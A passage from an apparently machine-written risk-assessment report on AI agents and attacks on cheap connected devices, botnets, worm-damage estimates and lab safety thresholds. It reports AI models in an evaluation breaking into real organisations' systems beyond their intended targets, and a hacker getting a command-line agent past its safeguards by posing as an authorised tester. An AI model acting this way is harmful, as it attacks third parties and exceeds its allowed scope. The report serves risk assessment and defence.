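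The most direct evidence about unprepared defenders came from an accident in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which were responsible for the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake in test environments run with Irregular gave them access.

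The models had no private copy of these targets and no one guiding them. They mostly needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Another published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, downloaded and ran it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

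Three incidents in 141,006 runs do not give a success rate against real organisations, because Anthropic intended the agents to attack artificial targets and the review was meant to find the rare runs that went beyond them. The first search also missed some runs. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found no other case as serious.

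The incidents suggest that some of the ability to hack cheap devices carries over to organisations. Some organisations have the same weak passwords and missing access checks, and an agent can exploit these without owning the target or having expert help. The incidents don't show whether agents can hack well-defended organisations, because in at least one incident the agent passed over thousands of other systems before it found one it could enter.

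## Using the demonstrations to estimate the risk of misuse

An agent's ability to break into devices is only one of the things that determine how much harm criminals will do with it. An assessor also needs to know how many people would try, how many devices they could reach and what the victims would lose. The simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply them:

expected harm per year = willing attackers × attempts each can afford × chance that an attempt succeeds × devices reached per success × loss per device × share of attacks that defences fail to stop

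The loss per device has to include losses to people other than its owner. The owner of a hijacked camera may lose nothing when a botnet uses it to help knock a stranger's website offline.

| Factor | What a device demonstration can show | Where better evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Willing attackers | Almost nothing | Past attacks, arrests, surveys |
| Attempts each can afford | Time and cost per device, if the account includes people's time | Criminals' own records |
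| Chance of success | That success is possible | Repeated trials that count failures |
| Devices reached | Whether the attack needs physical contact | Sales figures, internet scans |
| Loss per device | What an intruder could do, such as record secretly | Victims' reported losses |
| Share that defences fail to stop | Whether a fix already existed | Update rates, results of takedowns |

Most of the cases in the earlier sections provide some evidence about the second and third factors and very little about the others. The DJI vacuums are the main exception, because Azdoufal found out how many machines he could reach.

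### When cheaper expertise leads to more harm

An invented example shows why a large saving in one part of an attack can have a small effect on harm.

Suppose a criminal works 1,800 hours a year, and attacking one model of device takes 80 hours of expert analysis. An agent cuts the expert's time to 3 hours. If the attacks required no other work, the criminal could go from about 22 attempts a year to 600.

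But suppose each attempt also takes 100 hours of other work, such as finding reachable devices, running the servers that control them and selling access to customers. The agent then cuts the total from 180 hours to 103, and each criminal goes from 10 attempts a year to about 17. Say that 5% of attempts succeed, each success reaches 10,000 devices, the loss is $5 per device and defences stop half of the attacks. Expected harm rises from $500,000 a year to about $870,000, whereas multiplying the old figure by 27 would give more than $13 million.

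Harm might not rise at all. If the criminals can find customers for only ten botnets a year, the agent saves them work but doesn't increase the number they sell.

The agent could make a much bigger difference by bringing in new attackers. If it let 400 people without the expertise join the original 40, there would be eleven times as many attackers. The device projects do not test this, because experienced people ran most of them. A better test would give the same agent and camera to people with no security training.

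The 3 hours in the example are an expert's time, so they are not comparable with Schlarp's average of 2.6 hours of agent work per peripheral.

### What botnets managed without agents

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Criminals could already do a great deal to cheap devices, and an assessor needs to know what they could do in order to estimate uplift.

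*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that the botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in 2016 and peaked at about 600,000. Mirai spread by trying common default usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs. Its makers kept its behaviour simple, so it worked on many kinds of camera, router and video recorder without their having to study each one. The botnet carried out more than 15,000 denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

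Building Kimwolf, the botnet of more than two million devices, also took little analysis of individual products. Krebs on Security reported in January 2026 that the Android television boxes that made up most of the botnet had no built-in security or authentication. Anyone on the same network could take control of one.

The operators' achievement was getting onto those networks, which they did through residential proxy services. These services rent out ordinary people's internet connections so that customers can hide where their traffic comes from, and many failed to stop customers from reaching other devices in the same home. A guest whose phone contained a hidden proxy app could therefore expose the host's television box to attack just by joining the Wi-Fi. A home router still blocks most direct connections from strangers, but Kimwolf showed that it protects the home much less when a device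 inside is already relaying their traffic.

Kimwolf could also recover quickly. After one takedown of its control servers, it went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. On February 3, 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a newer version with a function that the developers had added in response to takedowns in December.

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against Kimwolf and three similar botnets. The US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* says the four had hijacked more than three million devices. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly fifty times the size of Mirai's first famous attack. In May, Ontario police arrested an Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf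 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

These figures allow a very rough estimate of the loss per device. The U.S. Justice Department attributes more than 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf and says some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. Operators often repeat a command, and Antonakakis and colleagues found about four commands for each Mirai attack. At the same ratio, Kimwolf would have made about 6,000 attacks. If each had cost its victim $50,000, which is probably too high for an average, the total would be $300 million, or $150 for each of the two million devices. This estimate leaves out losses from the advertising fraud and account takeovers that Kimwolf also made possible.

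A third botnet required no hacking of the devices. On November 2, 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. The boxes came with the malware, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google blames the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, which it says sold criminals access to its customers' devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) says the company intentionally built and ran the botnet for financial gain.

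### What the baseline implies for uplift

An agent that can analyse a television box in an afternoon would have added little to any of these botnets. Mirai's makers needed a list of passwords, XCPE's operator made the devices, and Kimwolf's targets had no protection to defeat. On this evidence, expert time per device did not limit the largest attacks on cheap products.

Kimwolf's operators did need a way into millions of homes, and they found one in the systems of a few proxy companies. Only a handful of criminals seem to have known about it. The flaw that exposed thousands of DJI vacuums was likewise on the manufacturer's servers. Agents may well help criminals find more flaws of this kind, and AISI's cloud exercise suggests that they can, but a test on a single device on a researcher's desk gives no evidence about whether they can.

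Botnets also compete for the same devices. Mirai shut down rival malware on the machines it infected, so a second botnet gets some of its devices from the first. If agents doubled the number of criminals building botnets, the number of hijacked devices would probably grow by much less.

Agents could still increase the harm in several ways. The easiest targets may run out as owners throw away unsafe boxes and proxy companies close the security gaps, and criminals would then have more use for agents that can analyze better-protected products. Agents also make it worthwhile to attack products that sold in small numbers. They could help operators rebuild after a takedown, although Kimwolf's operators already did this quickly.

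Agents could also change the type of harm. People running a denial-of-service attack use a camera only to send traffic, so they have no reason to care what kind it is. Someone who wants to record through it with the light off has to understand that model's firmware, as Claude did with Schlarp's webcam. Agents may therefore help blackmailers and spies more than they help botnet operators. This could mean far fewer victims, but a much greater loss for each.

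### Criminals who already use agents

Criminals have started using agents. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) draws on records of prompts that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers, where the attackers had been running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These records are useful to an assessor because they show what criminals ask for, which no researcher's demonstration can.

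ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent, which its operators direct through the messaging app Telegram. The botnet spreads between computers running Docker, software for packaging and running programs, when their owners have left Docker's controls exposed. These computers are mostly the machines of developers and companies, not household gadgets. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a hacker who created a small botnet got Google's command-line agent to help by telling it that he was an authorised security tester.

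A more serious case, a break-in at an internet provider, came to light in December. Microsoft linked it to a tool called CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The intruder accessed subscriber records and installed remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. An internet provider is a worrying target for owners of cheap devices because it manages the connections of many homes, but this attack was on the provider's own servers.

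There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of criminals using an agent to find a new flaw in a camera, television or similar product and then exploiting it on many devices. This is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because an agent used only to find the flaw might leave no trace on the victims' devices. Investigators who study the malware on an infected television box may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent worked out how to attack the box.

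Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, expects the nearer danger to be criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. He considers self-replicating AI less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. The known cases fit his view, and familiar attacks are enough to build a very large botnet from cheap devices.

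### An estimate for destructive worms

The most detailed public attempt to estimate harm from hacking ability is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers a different kind of attack, in which worms encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

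They chose this threat partly because it seems to depend on one scarce skill, developing what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit lets an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer, with at least an administrator's powers and without the victim clicking on anything. It must also work against more than 10 million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that someone leaked in April 2017. Both worms appeared within two months of the leak.

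People have long been willing to release worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers repeatedly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers, often to cause disruption or show off. Better security then made such attacks too difficult for most individual hackers. Halstead and Righetti argue that if AI restored the ability, some people would use it.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks, which avoids double-counting years in which two classes attack. For example, if one class had a 10% chance of attacking and another had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Multiplying that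 chance by the likely damage gives the expected harm from the first major worm.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were also to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. TheYquestions about total risk went to 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, two of whom answered only a shorter version.

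| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With the supposed AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack therefore roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The 41% is conditional on AI having an ability that nobody had shown it to have when 2026 began, so it is not a forecast for the real 2026.

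The increases are more believable than the dollar amounts. From 2009 to 2025, destructive worms of this size caused about $1 billion in damage a year on average, so even the respondents' figures without AI progress are about ten times that. Halstead and Righetti call those figures implausible and give more weight to their own model, in which the extra damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins of error.

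The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a shortened version of the report and could not discuss their answers with one another. No one can ever score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. There were so few experts that replacing one or two could have shifted the median considerably.

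The survey is also out of date, because its first round took place in July and August 2025, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical ability in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They don't think the condition has been met, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would meet it.

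None of this applies directly to cheap devices. The study excludes worms that build botnets and worms that change their own code after release, so it does not cover Kimwolf or the AI worms in the television-box and Toronto experiments. It is most useful to an assessor for its method, which is to identify the scarcest requirement of an attack and ask whether AI supplies it.

How much an agent's skill at writing exploits adds to the risk depends on the attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* looks at an attack causing $100 billion of damage, which would require blacking out around 100 million people for roughly a week. It finds no single narrow technical obstacle that AI could remove. An agent that writes excellent exploits could therefore greatly increase the risk from worms but have much less effect on the risk to the grid. It might have even less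 effect on the risk from botnets of television boxes, which hardly needed exploits.

### Flaws, fixes and product law

Not every flaw an agent finds will be used in an attack. The automated estimate of the chance that the Tapo camera's Wi-Fi settings flaw would be exploited within 30 days was only about 0.4%. But a product can also be at risk without any recorded flaw. For example, Kimwolf captured unprotected television boxes, and XCPE came from the factory.

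A fix helps only once it is installed on the device. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had installed a software update after around 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of updates to widely used software now arrive within two weeks to three months. They expect AI to help people find flaws and write exploits and fixes faster, but to do less to speed up installation. Attackers would therefore gain at first, because they could exploit flaws before users install the fixes. Defenders could gain later, as manufacturers use AI to remove flaws before a product goes on sale.

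That later stage never comes for unbranded and abandoned devices already in people's homes. Rebooting a device removed Mirai but did not change the default password that Mirai had used to infect it.

The best results against recent botnets came from companies that could act without the owners. According to Krebs on Security, the security startup Synthient warned proxy providers about the weakness that Kimwolf was using, and dozens of them fixed it, which helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces. Criminals lost their main way of reaching the television boxes, although the boxes themselves were no safer. Google's action against XCPE likewise targeted the servers and domains that controlled the boxes. An estimate based only on whether owners install updates therefore misses an important part of the defence.

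The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the products themselves. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from September 11, 2026, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its other requirements start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure settings and generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

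The Act could greatly reduce the number of devices with default passwords and missing updates, but only slowly. Its main requirements generally apply only to products that go on sale after the 2027 date, although the reporting duty also covers those already on the market. Someone who buys a camera this year gets no new right to updates, and the camera may stay in use into the 2030s. The law will also be hard to enforce against anonymous brands sold through online marketplaces, which supplied many of Kimwolf's devices.

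AI developers can also restrict access to their models. The GovAI survey covered two such policies. One is to keep the model private and train it to refuse requests for exploits. The other is to give selected defenders unrestricted use of it for four months before releasing it for anyone to download. The median respondent in both groups thought each policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but individual estimates varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Owners of Tapo cameras waited almost five months for TP-Link just to tell them about its fixes, so four months would be too short for them.

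### Where laboratories set their thresholds

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta include the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy does not. The company still tests for hacking ability, however, and at first gave only about 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos.

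The highest level in OpenAI's framework, Critical, concerns attacks on well-protected systems, so breaking into a webcam that checks its firmware only against a checksum is almost no evidence that a model has reached that level. The 2025 version of the framework also has a lower level, High, for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

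A device demonstration could count as evidence for the High level only if the flaw gives access to many other people's devices and the agent found and exploited it largely alone. None of the cases clearly meets both conditions. Codex needed a foothold and repeated corrections. Claude took over Schlarp's key light with little help, but the light is normally reachable only from its own network. Azdoufal reached thousands of vacuums, but it isn't clear how much of that was Claude's work.

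The bar in the GovAI study requires a flaw to affect 10 million systems, which would exclude most device flaws. A flaw in a shared component could affect that many. The Bluetooth kit mentioned in the first section is in more than a billion connected devices, but its flaws still don't meet the bar because an attacker needs the user to do something first.

The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes. Halstead and Righetti note that OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage, while California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion. The California threshold applies to a single incident, but Kimwolf's harm was spread over thousands of attacks, none of which came close to that amount. A model could make botnets and spying through household cameras considerably worse without reaching either threshold.

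This is a reasonable way to run a framework for extreme risks, but it lets a company truthfully report that its model is below the threshold even if the model adds to everyday crime. Companies mostly handle such misuse through usage rules and account monitoring, neither of which works on a model that criminals have downloaded.

### What a demonstration should report

Researchers could make device demonstrations much more useful to an assessor by recording a few more things as they work:

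- The exact product and firmware version, whether the manufacturer still supports it, whether a fix already existed and roughly how many units are in use.
- What the agent had at the start, including physical access, a foothold, source code, special tools and other people's published work on the same product.
- Which model and harness the researchers used, on what date, and whether any safeguards were switched off or got in the way.
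- Every device and every attempt, including the ones they gave up on, and the rule they used for deciding when to stop.
- People's working hours, separately from the agent's, with a record of each correction and whether it took expert knowledge.
- The total cost, including model use, equipment and broken devices.
- The furthest step the agent reached, how the researchers confirmed it, and whether the attack also worked on a second unit that nobody had opened or prepared.
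- What a stranger would need in order to use the attack on somebody else's device.
- How the same job went without the agent, using conventional tools or a person of similar skill.
- When the manufacturer learned of the flaw, when it released a fix and, if anyone knows, how many owners have installed it.

Schlarp's account covers more of this list than most accounts do. If he had also recorded his own hours and listed every device he tried, readers could have estimated how much effort an attempt takes and how likely it is to succeed.

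The comparison without an agent takes the most work, because somebody has to do the same task twice, and none of the device projects includes one. Researchers could reduce the work by giving the agent a product that an expert had already analysed and timed, as Bishop Fox did with its SonicWall image. They would have to check that the expert's findings were not public, since the agent might otherwise look them up.

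Almost none of this information would help a criminal. Guan and colleagues withheld important parts of their worm's design but still published how often it failed and why. Researchers who find a flaw in a camera that is still on sale can do the same, withholding the working exploit until owners have had time to install a fix.
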